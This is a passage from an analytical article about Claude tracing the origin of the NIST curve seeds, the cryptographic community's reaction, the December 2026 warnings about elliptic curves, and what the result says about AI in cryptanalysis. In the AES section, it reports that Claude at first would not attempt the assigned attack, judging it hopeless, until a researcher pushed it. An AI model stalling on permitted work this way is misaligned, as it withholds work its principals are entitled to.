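The October finding complements the older argument by covering rare weaknesses. Mathematicians could easily have missed one, but the NSA could not have produced a curve with it from so few options. The older argument covers common weaknesses, which were within the agency's reach but which outsiders had a better chance of discovering. Bernstein and Lange never accepted that a weakness is easy to discover just because it affects many curves, and the finding does not refute them on that point. Someone who still suspects the prime curves now has to believe that the public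 has missed a fairly common weakness since 1997 and that the NSA searched through many clock readings to exploit it.

### Casual seeds, backdoors and security

News reports of the finding often conflated three claims that rest on very different evidence: that the NSA made the seeds casually, that it didn't use them to plant a backdoor, and that the curves are secure.

Anyone can regenerate the prime-curve seeds, so it is as certain as anything in this history that they came from an ordinary generator. The program very likely took its starting values from a clock. We can only infer from these facts that the people involved acted in good faith, though Cook treats this as part of the discovery when he writes that Solinas found the seeds "in good faith". We can't tell from the reconstructed program what Solinas intended, or even who ran it, but it is consistent with someone needing arbitrary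 numbers and using a convenient library function.

According to Owen, Anthropic's view is that the findings make deliberate backdoors "much less plausible". Antipov likewise says that the finding makes a planted weakness much harder to believe in, but doesn't prove mathematically that nobody looked for a hidden property. Cook's claim that Anthropic's researchers "showed that the NIST curves were not seeded with a backdoor" is therefore too strong.

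Valsorda wrote "completely rule out" about one technique with known requirements, and the number of options justifies that wording. For backdoors in general, including ones that rely on a common weakness nobody has published, "much less plausible" is the right wording.

The finding is almost no evidence about whether the curves are secure. Anthropic set out "to settle concerns about ECDSA", but the finding could address only concerns about the NSA's conduct. An honestly chosen curve can still be weak by bad luck. If one acceptable curve in 2²⁵ were weak, an honest designer publishing the first usable curve would have about a 1 in 34 million chance of picking a weak one. An attack that works on all or most elliptic curves is a far more serious possibility. It would break P-256 along with rivals like Curve25519, regardless of where the seeds came from.

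Confidence in the curves still rests mainly on decades of failed attempts to break them. The published coefficients are the same as they were before October 2026, so any attack that would have worked then would still work. TWiT's summary obscures this by going from the discovery of the generator to telling security professionals that they can "breathe easier". It also calls the NSA's methods "routine, transparent". They were routine, but outsiders did not know them for more than 25 years.

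The pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026), in *The weird part isn’t the crypto — it’s the timestamp*, correctly points out that finding the origin of the seeds and calling the parameters secure are "not the same claim", but also calls the generator a "very weak way to generate the seeds", which may lead readers to worry about the wrong thing. The seeds are public once the standard appears, so being predictable does them no harm, whereas an attacker could recover a private key generated with lrand48 by trying every likely clock reading. SHA-1 removes the generator's visible patterns before they can reach b, and the curve still has to pass the same tests as any other.

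The finding can reasonably change how much people trust the choice of curves. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, calls the answer "reassuring" and says it strengthens confidence in the cryptography behind much of the web. Robinson wrote for the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit that runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt. More confidence is sensible for people whose main worry was that the NSA had picked the seeds, but those who already thought a backdoor very unlikely have less reason to change their estimate of how secure the curves are.

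## How cryptographers and industry responded

Valsorda heard the answer about 40 hours before the public did. At 01:07:51 UTC on 15 October 2026, ten people from Anthropic claimed his bounty: Nicholas Carlini, Paul Crowley, Ava Howell, Iain McGinniss, Amir Omidi, Lucy Sweet, Henry de Valence, Zack Voase, Steve Weis and John Wood. They had all five seeds, so they won both halves of the prize. They gave it to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which under the bounty's terms tripled it from $12,288 to $36,864. (The odd sums are 12 and 36 times 1,024, a programmer's version of a round thousand.)

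Two of the ten had already been involved with the puzzle. Valsorda had credited Weis's research on the passphrase story with inspiring the bounty, and Omidi had contributed money to the prize, which he later won and gave away.

On 29 October, ISRG published a statement thanking everyone involved. In it, Robinson argued that unexplained numbers do harm even if nothing is wrong with them, because doubt "chips away at trust" in systems that much of the web relies on. Valsorda likewise wrote that the speculation had damaged confidence in sound cryptography. ISRG was not neutral, since it had just received the money, and its statement ends with an appeal for donations. Robinson also wrote that two NSA engineers generated the seeds. Solinas remembered this, but the reconstruction does not show it.

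Cook went further and wrote that suspicion had held back adoption of the curves. This is partly true. The remote-login program OpenSSH, for example, made Curve25519 its default for agreeing on keys in 2014, the year after the Snowden disclosures. But Curve25519 was also fast and easy to implement, so it is hard to tell how many of its users were avoiding the NSA.

### Valsorda's preference for the NIST curves

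Valsorda wrote that he would now personally recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519 and the two systems built on it, X25519 for agreeing on keys and Ed25519 for signatures. Anthropic had not drawn that conclusion. He saw the discovery about the seeds as completing a "rehabilitation arc", after three earlier improvements that protect against programmers' mistakes.

One of them concerns the secret number k that an ECDSA signer picks for each message. Using the same k twice gives away the private key. Suppose that someone on the toy curve with seventeen points has the private key d = 3 and signs two messages with k = 2. Since 2G = (5, 1), r is 5 both times. If the messages hash to 9 and 4, the values of s are 12 and 1. Anyone who sees both signatures can then calculate, modulo 17:

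1. k = (9 − 4)/(12 − 1) = 5/11 = 2, because 2 × 11 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5.
2. d = (12 × 2 − 9)/5 = 15/5 = 3.

Deterministic signing avoids this by computing k from the private key and the message, so a faulty random number generator can't cause a repeat. Hedged signing also mixes in fresh randomness, which makes the calculation harder to spy on or disturb.

Valsorda also cites formally verified code for arithmetic modulo p. Multiplying 256-bit numbers involves carrying digits between several machine words, and a carry error that affects one input in many billions can escape ordinary testing. Fiat-Crypto, an MIT project, produces code with a computer-checked proof that the code gives the right answer for every input.

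The third improvement is a set of addition formulas that Renes, Costello and Batina published in 2015. The usual rule for adding points has exceptions. If a program uses it to add G to itself, the slope (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) becomes 0/0, so the program must detect that the points are equal and use the tangent instead. Handling these exceptions can introduce bugs or let an attacker learn something from how long the calculation takes. The 2015 formulas are "complete", meaning one calculation works for every pair of points on the curve.

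These are good reasons to stop avoiding the NIST curves, but they don't show that the NIST curves are better. They have only caught up with Ed25519 and Curve25519 in these three respects. Ed25519 has always computed k from the key and the message, its curve also has complete addition formulas, and Fiat-Crypto also produces code for Curve25519.

The NIST prime curves do have one advantage that Valsorda doesn't mention: the number of points on each is prime, whereas on Curve25519 it is eight times a prime. Curve25519 therefore has a few points that give zero when multiplied by eight. A protocol designer who forgets about them may, for example, treat two public keys as different when they behave identically. In Fox-IT's *A jq255 elliptic curve specification and a retrospective*, a cryptographer who designs newer curves reports still running into such problems regularly.

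### The case for Curve25519

Bernstein's case for his own curve did not depend on the NSA having done anything wrong. In the slides for a talk he gave eleven months before the discovery, he listed curve manipulation as a "potential problem" and invalid-curve attacks as a "definite problem" (Bernstein, 2025, *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*).

An invalid-curve attack exploits the fact that b does not appear in the usual formulas for adding and doubling points. A program that doesn't check the points it receives may calculate on a different curve without detecting the error. The point (3, 0), for instance, is not on the toy curve y² = x³ − 3x + 1 modulo 11, but it is on the curve with b = 4, where adding it to itself gives zero. If the victim multiplies it by a private key d, the result is (3, 0) when d is odd and zero when d is even. An attacker who can tell from the program's reaction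 which result occurred learns one bit of the key. Using points whose multiples return to zero every three, five or seven steps, the attacker can learn the remainder of d on division by those numbers, and enough remainders determine d.

Researchers described this attack in 2000. Bernstein lists vulnerabilities announced from 2015 to 2023 in Java, OpenSSL, Bluetooth and the Wi-Fi standard WPA3, among others. He points out that software without the check passes the usual correctness tests.

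In X25519 the two sides exchange only x-coordinates. Every possible x belongs to a point on either Curve25519 or its twist, and Bernstein chose the curve so that both are hard to attack. None of Valsorda's three improvements guarantees that a program for P-256 will check incoming points, but a careful library checks them. The attack doesn't affect ordinary ECDSA signing, where the signer multiplies only the base point.

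Bernstein has separate objections to ECDSA. In 2014 he wrote on his blog that it was "reasonable if you don't care about simplicity, speed, and security". In 2019 he argued there that the signature family that includes Ed25519 had held up better against Minerva, an attack that recovers private keys from small leaks about k, the secret number used in each signature, because its designers had foreseen such leaks.

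The origin of a curve is a small part of this comparison. SafeCurves has eleven requirements, and only one of them, rigidity, concerns it. Curve25519 still does better on that one. Its equation is

y² = x³ + 486662x² + x (mod 2²⁵⁵ − 19).

Bernstein explains that 2²⁵⁵ − 19 is the fastest prime of about 256 bits, that this form of equation is the fastest for agreeing on keys, and that 486662 is the first coefficient that meets his security criteria. He says he controlled only the size and the details of the criteria. A designer free to choose the clock reading for P-256 could have had about a billion options.

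Valsorda's recommendation irritated some of Bernstein's admirers. The Russian site Linux.org.ru carried a news item on the discovery, *Claude выяснил, откуда взялись параметры эллиптических кривых NIST* (2026), and one reader commented that the advice had no technical basis and came from a personal quarrel. The prime number of points is a technical reason, even if Valsorda didn't give it. Another reader thought that Bernstein could be trusted to design ciphers but state agencies could not, although rigid curves were meant to make trust in the designer unnecessary.

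The choice between the two families soon mattered much less. On 2 December, Valsorda (2026) wrote in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that P-256 and Curve25519 were both probably broken or significantly weaker than people had thought.

### An objection that remains

Neither Bernstein nor Lange seems to have responded to the discovery. On 16 November, the index of Bernstein's blog had no entry later than 14 August, although he also posts on social media.

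In his 2025 slides, he asked whether the P-256 seed was random or the hash of a joke, and answered that either way the NSA "could have searched for a weak curve". This objection still applies to fairly common weaknesses. For those, defenders of the curves rely on Koblitz and Menezes's argument that outside researchers would have noticed them.

Bernstein calls this a "bad answer" and gives examples of weaknesses that cryptographers missed. The encryption method OCB2 was published in 2004, standardized in 2009 and broken in 2019. Another, XCBv2, went unbroken from 2007 to 2024. He also says that cryptographers dismissed the idea of a backdoor in DSA in 1992, and that researchers showed in 2016 that one was feasible. Koblitz and Menezes had used the DSA episode as an example of baseless suspicion, so their account needs correcting on this point.

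The examples show that a flaw can remain in a published standard for a long time. They are weaker evidence about elliptic curves, which far more people have tried to break than OCB2 or XCBv2, but they are still a good reason not to treat the absence of a known attack as proof of security.

Koblitz, Menezes and Schneier do not appear to have commented publicly on the discovery. Matthew Green, who had contributed to the prize, does not appear to have written about the seeds either, although in July he wrote about Anthropic's attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and a weakened version of the cipher AES in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026).

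NIST and the NSA also seem to have said nothing about them. The NSA's silence matters most, because only the agency is likely to have records that could explain why the program skipped eleven usable curves or how it chose the base point of P-256.

### Errors in the coverage

Steve Gibson discussed the discovery on his podcast *Security Now* on 20 October. According to TWiT's summary, he argued that outsiders can now audit the seeds themselves and concentrate on whether the mathematics is sound. That is reasonable, but the summary also claims that the parameters "no longer hold secrets", which is wrong because most of the base points remain unexplained. TWiT labels the summary as AI-generated and human-reviewed, so the overstatement may not be Gibson's.

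Claude worked from the seeds back to the clock. The summary also wrongly gives the impression that Claude started generators from various clock readings and looked for matches.

Cook's article refers to "the seeds, the *b*'s", as if they were the same numbers. The difference matters because each *b* is derived from a hash of its seed, which kept the NSA from picking *b* directly.

Claude did not crack ECDSA, though a headline such as TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* could also give a hurried reader that impression. Knowing when the NSA started a program in 1997 does not help anyone find a private key. The Linux.org.ru item said that Claude had neither broken ECDSA nor found a general way to forge signatures. EconoTimes' *Claude AI Uncovers NSA Curve Mystery, Sparks Satoshi Debate* (2026) cautioned that the discovery did not conclusively prove the NIST curves free of vulnerabilities.

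### The discussion about Bitcoin

Nicolas Bacca, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, responded to the news with "Checkmate Satoshi", and later said he was joking. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, had chosen the curve secp256k1 instead of P-256. Because secp256k1 is not one of the NIST curves and has no seed, the discovery has no bearing on its security.

Pete Kim, who leads Coinbase Wallet, suggested that fear of an NSA backdoor had helped much to make secp256k1 the preferred curve for Bitcoin and Ethereum, and that the discovery weakened this suspicion. EconoTimes noted that nobody has established why Nakamoto chose the curve. Even if Nakamoto distrusted the seeds, an explanation from 2026 can't show that the distrust was unreasonable at the time. Bitcoin hit a two-year low in early December, but the news then was the NSA's new advice on encryption, as Constantin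 reported in *Prince* (2026).

Adam Back, the chief executive of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, criticised the NSA for not disclosing a reproducible method in the first place. The NSA would have needed to publish only the name of a library function, and a starting value and a candidate number for each curve.

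## What the December 2026 warnings about cryptography change

In October, Anthropic told readers of its post about the seeds that they did not need to do anything. Less than seven weeks later, it joined other technology companies in urging organisations to replace the whole family of cryptography that includes P-256. AI companies had found new weaknesses in systems that people use every day, and those who know the details are keeping them secret.

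### What the government and the companies announced

On 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, which hold the government's classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms that should resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could solve the discrete logarithm problem quickly. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's reason, which was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use".

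The same day, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". That night, Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the move to post-quantum algorithms.

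On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up their plans, starting with high-risk systems, and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST also promised an earlier date for retiring the old algorithms.

Soghoian points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to be about something else, a set of papers on lattice problems that Anthropic published on 30 November. The new post-quantum standards rely on these problems. The attack in the papers has no practical use, because it would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe", as Steven Bellovin writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

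On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the secret findings were theirs and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. Each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but the companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. In June, President Trump had given federal agencies until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

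Neither the companies nor NIST named an algorithm. The NSA listed algorithms for operators to find and remove, but Matishak and Martin note that it did not call any of them broken and that all of them already lacked its approval for classified systems.

### What the press has reported

The most specific account so far is a *New York Times* article of 7 December, which Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays through the news site Decrypt. People familiar with the matter told the *Times* that the discoveries include "a serious mathematical attack" on elliptic curve cryptography. Anthropic found it in October, and OpenAI largely replicated it in November. Some of them said the attack was not merely theoretical and needed no quantum computer. The *Times* could not establish how severe it was.

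One source said the reported breakthrough seemed to affect only a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats this detail, but neither account explains what "weaker" means or identifies a curve. It could well mean shorter keys, which would fit P-256.

Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier added a note to a blog post of 3 December, saying that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier did not know the details, and he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If someone found one that took 2¹¹⁰, cryptographers would call the curve broken even though nobody could carry out the attack.

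British officials have also suggested that an attack would be difficult. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that he was not worried about criminals using AI to carry one out, and that this would "continue to be the domain of national security". According to the *Times*, American officials mainly fear that a state such as China could repeat the discovery and decrypt data it has collected over about the past 15 years.

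There is less agreement about RSA. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The *Financial Times* reported that RSA was not affected. Prince may just have been giving cautious advice, since organisations will eventually have to replace both. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

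The details may stay secret for some time. The NSA is considering security clearances for researchers who use AI on sensitive cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work.

### What outsiders read into the NSA's list

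Five days before the *Times* article, Valsorda had concluded that the problem was with 256-bit elliptic curves. He based this on the NSA's list of algorithms to look for, which includes every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, as well as EdDSA, the signature family that Ed25519 belongs to. RSA is not on the list, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to post-quantum signatures.

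In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) trusts Valsorda's judgment but infers less from the list. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi made a similar point. This is a good objection, because if the NSA would have published the same list anyway, the list isn't evidence that it has learned something new.

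Two details are harder to explain by habit. In a footnote, the NSA allows 2,048-bit RSA where old systems require it, but it makes no such exception for P-256, which was supposed to be harder to break by the usual estimates. The NSA also now permits combining Curve25519 with a post-quantum algorithm for agreeing on keys, after years of opposing such combinations. Valsorda takes this as a sign of how rushed the agency is. Old equipment could explain the first detail, and any urgent reason to leave the old algorithms could explain the second.

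The later press reports and Google's behaviour make Valsorda's conclusion more likely than it was on 2 December. int08h reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, and that Google is encouraging websites to replace their own P-256 keys. Axios names Google among the companies that told the NSA about their progress on breaking encryption, so Google may know more than the public does. But the claim that P-256 in particular is weak still rests on inference and on Schneier's unnamed source.

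An eavesdropper can record an encrypted conversation now and decrypt it years later, but a forged ECDSA signature is useful only while someone still accepts the key. Replacing ECDSA keys in time therefore solves most of the problem. However, Valsorda explains that a system stays vulnerable until it has stopped trusting every weak key, including old ones that its owner no longer uses.

### Why the October result still stands

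None of this affects the reconstruction of the seeds. The generator would still produce the P-256 seed even if someone published a fast attack on the curve.

The suspicion about the seeds makes sense only if some values of the coefficient b are weak and others are not. A weakness in elliptic curves generally, or in all curves of a certain size, would exist whatever the value of b.

A general weakness would neither revive the suspicion nor refute it. The NSA could in principle still have looked for a special weakness in b, though an agency that could already break every curve of that size would have had little reason to.

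The curves on the NSA's list also don't divide according to where they came from:

| Curve | Origin of its coefficients | NSA guidance, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | NSA seed, run of 16 August 1997 | find and replace |
| Curve25519 (in Ed25519) | Bernstein's published criteria, no seed | find and replace |
| secp256k1 | no seed | find and replace |
| P-384 | NSA seed, run of 30 August 1997 | acceptable for now |
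| P-521 | NSA seed, run of 8 August 1997 | acceptable for now |

The NSA had no part in choosing Curve25519, so if that curve is as weak as Valsorda thinks, a manipulated seed cannot be the reason. The NSA still accepts P-384, although its seed came from the same program as P-256's, two weeks later. The difference between P-384 and the other two curves is its larger size.

No public evidence suggests a weakness that affects only some values of b. If somebody published one, the October result would make it much easier to investigate, because researchers could test both P-256 and the usable curve that the program passed over at the 876th candidate. If P-256 had the weakness and almost all other curves lacked it, people would have good reason to suspect the NSA again.

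The December news weakens one argument for trusting the seeds, Koblitz and Menezes's belief that outsiders would have noticed a large class of weak curves. If the *Times* is right, outside mathematicians missed a serious attack on elliptic curves for about four decades. The argument still has some force, because missing a difficult general attack is different from missing a large class of weak curves. But Bernstein called the argument a "bad answer" in 2025, and the news supports his objection better than the examples he gave then.

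Valsorda recommended the NIST curves in October. By December he was working on replacing both P-256 and Curve25519, though he had not changed his mind about where the seeds came from.

### Whether the NSA already knew

If the weaknesses have always existed, someone may have found them earlier. Whether anyone did is the underlying question in the affair, according to Soghoian, who says that only people with access to classified information can answer it.

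*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) makes the most detailed argument. Wang suspects that the NSA had an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit curves by 2015, and that it is warning people now because AI has made the secret impossible to keep. He says Alfred Menezes suspects the same.

Wang starts from the list of approved algorithms that the NSA issued in 2015 to replace Suite B. After encouraging people for ten years to move from RSA to elliptic curves, the agency dropped P-256, brought back RSA, and advised vendors who had not yet switched to elliptic curves not to spend much money on switching. It required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves, which meant P-384, but accepted 128 bits from RSA and from Diffie-Hellman, an older way of agreeing on keys.

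The NSA said it was preparing for quantum computers. Wang finds this unconvincing, because a large quantum computer would break RSA too, and nobody was close to building one in 2015. He also doubts that the NSA could be confident in P-384 now if it had learned of the attack only a few weeks earlier, since new attacks often improve quickly. He thinks the agency has known about the attack for years and has satisfied itself that it does not extend to larger curves.

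The 2015 change puzzled Koblitz and Menezes as well, and they wrote *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* mainly to discuss it. Several of the explanations they considered require no secret attack:

- The NSA was thinking mainly of government users and their suppliers. Many of them still used RSA, and moving to elliptic curves would have meant paying for two changes instead of one.
- The NSA may have expected 3,072-bit RSA to hold out longer than P-256 against early quantum computers, because breaking it would take a larger machine.
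- After the Snowden disclosures, the NSA may have wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves for political reasons.

The first explanation fits the NSA's statement at the time that some older systems would be around for much longer than it had planned. It also answers Wang's question about why the agency would bring back RSA if it feared quantum computers. The older systems already had RSA, so keeping it took no extra work, while raising it to the 192-bit level would have required much longer and slower keys. The explanation holds even if quantum computers were far off, because the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, as Bellovin notes on SMBlog.

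The NSA did not single out P-256. The 2015 list also left out AES-128 and SHA-256, Suite B's cipher and hash function at the same 128-bit level, neither of which uses elliptic curves. The agency seems to have dropped the lower of Suite B's two levels and then made an exception for older systems that used RSA.

Wang's question about P-384 also has an ordinary answer. The NSA recommends the curve only as a stopgap, and an agency with no special knowledge might also have chosen the strongest algorithms it had already approved.

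Wang also cites the NSA's long opposition to combining elliptic curves with post-quantum algorithms. He thinks the agency may have seen no point in keeping elliptic curves because it knew they were weak. The agency's stated reason was that combinations are complicated and less efficient. Valsorda finds that reason more believable now that the NSA has dropped its opposition in an emergency. Wang concedes that the agency could have allowed combinations with P-384, and can only guess that it didn't because it was afraid of revealing too much.

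These explanations make the 2015 list weak evidence that the NSA had a secret attack, though they don't rule one out. The NSA would have had a reason to keep an attack secret, since so much of the world's internet traffic relied on 256-bit curves. But NIST approved P-256 again for federal agencies in 2023, so the NSA would have had to let much of its own government keep using a curve it knew to be weak.

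Even if Wang is right, his evidence is about 2015, not the 1990s. The NSA was still recommending P-256 for classified communications in 2005, which would have been reckless if it had known of a practical attack. An attack it discovered later would have come at least seven years too late to influence the choice of seeds.

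## What the result shows about AI in cryptographic research

If *The New York Times* has its dates right, Anthropic's unreleased models produced two results about elliptic curves in October 2026. One is the secret attack behind the December warnings, which Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed only in general terms. Outsiders can examine only the other, the reconstruction of the seeds. Owen quotes Anthropic's description of the reconstruction as "not a cryptographic break, new attack, or weakness in the ECDSA curves".

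### The run and the people around it

Faridi reports that the Anthropic employee who put the question to Claude did not mention the passphrase story, which other employees had already pursued without success. But Claude may still have known it. By October 2026, Weis's article, the bounty announcement and Solinas's emails had all been on the web for about two years or more, so Claude's training data probably included some of them. Claude may have known the story and set it aside, which would be more impressive, or the story may never have come up. A full transcript would show which happened, but Anthropic does not appear to have published one. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic's July post about two new attacks, did come with the model's reasoning from the session that produced the key idea for one of them.

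Anthropic has not released the model that solved the seeds, and the number of attempts does not appear to be public either. That number matters a great deal for judging how capable Claude is, though not for checking the answer, which only requires comparing the regenerated bytes with the seeds. If a single run had a 5 percent chance of success, fifty runs would produce at least one success about 92 percent of the time, and an account of the successful run would read the same as if it had been the only one. The choice of puzzle raises the same problem, since a company that tries its model on many old puzzles will tend to write about the ones it solves.

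How Claude and the staff divided the work is also unclear. Anthropic's headline credits Claude, while Valsorda's announcement credits the ten employees who claimed the bounty with solving the riddle and never mentions Claude. Somebody at Anthropic chose the problem and decided how to word it, and people wrote up the answer. Valsorda then checked it with his own program.

### The case that Claude out-thought the experts

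Everything Claude needed to trace the seeds had been public since 2000. NIST had printed the seeds, Unix systems came with the generator, and the LLL algorithm was by then eighteen years old. In four of the binary-curve seeds, the telltale zero bits were visible in the first digit of each word. Nobody published the connection for 26 years, even though Valsorda was offering money for the answer during the last three.

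The experts had also wrongly assumed that the seeds were hashes of some inputs, and the bounty was for finding those inputs. Claude dropped that assumption when it guessed that the seeds had come directly from a 1990s C library.

Besides making a good guess, Claude had to write a scanner, switch to a stronger tool for the prime-curve seeds and run the generator backwards. A mistake at any of these steps could have ended the attempt. Claude completed them all and then explained six base points as well.

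Claude's breadth of knowledge may have helped, because the solution draws on an ANSI standard, the habits of C programmers in the 1990s and lattice reduction, and few people know all three well. Valsorda had aimed his bounty at password crackers, whose skills would have been ideal if the seeds had been hashes.

Steve Gibson drew the broadest conclusion. According to TWiT's summary of his podcast, he thought that an AI solving a riddle that had long stumped human experts "signals a new era" for mathematics and science as well as cryptanalysis.

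### The case that it was mostly search

Gibson's conclusion depends partly on how hard the experts had tried, and there is little sign that many tried very hard. For the first decade or so, critics of the curves mainly discussed what the NSA could have done with its freedom to choose seeds. Bernstein and Lange later spent some computer time on joke sentences and then moved on. A bounty of $12,288 is a modest incentive for a specialist, and most practitioners already trusted the curves. The problem went unsolved for the 26 years the seeds had been public, but that is a poor measure of how much work people had put into it.

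The people who did search had a good reason to look in the wrong place. Solinas was a first-hand witness, and people are normally sensible to believe a witness over a theory about library functions. But his recollection was mistaken, and the employee who questioned Claude did not pass it on. The comparison between Claude and the other searchers is therefore unfair, because they did not have the same information.

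Cook makes the sceptical argument in a footnote to his article on the discovery, where he writes that finding the seeds "required a lot of brute force". He concedes that thinking of possibilities to check took some cleverness, but calls even that "sorta brute force at a higher level of abstraction". He concludes that the result does not make language models a threat to encryption, because looking for weaknesses in cryptography is different from looking for seeds.

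Taken literally, the first claim is doubtful, because LLL calculates the hidden state instead of trying all the possibilities. But Cook has a point about the ideas. A C library of the 1990s offered only a handful of random number generators, and there are not many natural ways to cut their output into 20-byte blocks. A model that can list them all can try each one, and a wrong guess takes almost no effort to rule out. A match of 160 bits confirms a right guess beyond doubt. These conditions are very favourable for an AI system, because it can make many wrong guesses and needs no judgement to recognise a right one.

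People could have done the computation too, but they had not thought of looking at library generators. The BADA55 search was about 250 times larger than a search through every clock reading in 1997 and 1998 would have been.

Whether that idea counts as insight or search depends on how many others Claude tried first. Human cryptanalysts also try one approach after another, and part of their skill is trying the promising ones early. If the C library was Claude's second or third hypothesis, Claude showed good judgement about what a programmer in 1997 was likely to have done, but if it was the two-hundredth, Cook's description fits better. The half-hour limit suggests that Claude tried few hypotheses, although a computer can test many simple ones in that time.

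### How to tell the two readings apart

The most direct experiment would be to repeat the run many times, including the passphrase story in the question half the time. If Claude did equally well with and without the story, it would be hard to argue that the experts failed only because of Solinas's false memory. If Claude responded to the story by hashing jokes about pay rises, the employee's decision to leave it out would deserve much of the credit.

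Repeating the test with public models would show whether the result depended on something special about the unreleased one. It would also give a success rate, which a single reported run cannot. Because the answer has been on the web since 16 October, the models would need training data that ends before that date and no internet access. Giving the same question to a few good programmers who had never heard of the affair would also be useful. If a student solved it in a weekend, that would considerably strengthen the sceptical reading.

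Nobody appears to have published any of these experiments.

The unsolved parts of the puzzle offer another test, and no model can have memorised the answers. Nobody knows why the program skipped eleven usable candidates, how it produced the seed for B-163, or where the base point of P-256 came from. Correct answers to the last two questions would be about as easy to check as the seeds were. Success would be strong evidence that Claude's first result was not a fluke, but failure would be weaker evidence that it was, because the answer may depend on a program that no longer exists outside the NSA.

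### The July attacks on HAWK and AES

In July, three months before the seed result, Anthropic published two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. It was already public knowledge, then, that at least one AI company was looking for weaknesses in cryptography when Cook wrote in October of "speculation" that AI companies were doing this. The two attacks are new cryptanalysis, so they are much better evidence than the seeds on the question Cook raised.

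HAWK is a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. After two years of expert review, it had reached the third round of a NIST selection process that began in 2022. The new attack reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a private key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have to double the size of its keys to restore the security they had promised, and larger keys would remove much of the reason to prefer HAWK to its competitors.

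The other attack is on a weakened form of AES-128, a version of the standard cipher that protects most encrypted data. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's security margin. The new attack breaks seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack. It is far from practical, because the attacker first needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs under the same key. At a billion inputs a second, this would take about 1.3 quadrillion years.

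The three results compare as follows:

| | NIST seeds | HAWK | Seven-round AES-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Claude found | the origin of published numbers | a faster attack on a proposed standard | a faster attack on a weakened cipher |
| Time to find it | under 30 minutes | about 60 hours, including checks | about a week |
| Known human part in the search | posing the question | occasional advice on managing the work | building the software framework, then urging Claude to persist |
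| How people check it | rerun the generator | run the attack on the smallest version | study the analysis, since nobody can run the attack |

Each of the July attacks cost roughly $100,000 in model use. At the HAWK work's hourly rate, half an hour would cost about $830, although the model that solved the seeds may have cost more or less to run.

#### How much the people helped

The researcher who supervised the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics HAWK relies on. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel, and the researcher mostly told them how to keep track of their ideas or which software to use for checking. One copy rejected the idea that led to the attack because it seemed infeasible. A second copy took it further, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked.

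Claude at first would not try to attack AES, reporting that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem impossible and need prompting, and Claude then rewrote its instructions to look for new ideas. Once the target was seven rounds, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages in three days. They contained no cryptography and amounted to telling Claude to stop looking for easy results or easier targets.

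This episode bears on the missing passphrase experiment. Claude had apparently absorbed the experts' view that AES was hopeless, which held it back until somebody told it to carry on. It might have absorbed their belief in the passphrase too if the employee had begun with the story. In both cases the person contributed little technical knowledge but may have made a large difference by keeping Claude away from a discouraging or misleading assumption.

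Checking the results took far more human effort than prompting Claude. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack, which Claude had found in a week. Anthropic says its staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate the attack and write the paper. The HAWK attack was easier to check because it can be run on the smallest version, and a program that recovers private keys is convincing even to readers who don't follow the theory.

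#### Green's assessment

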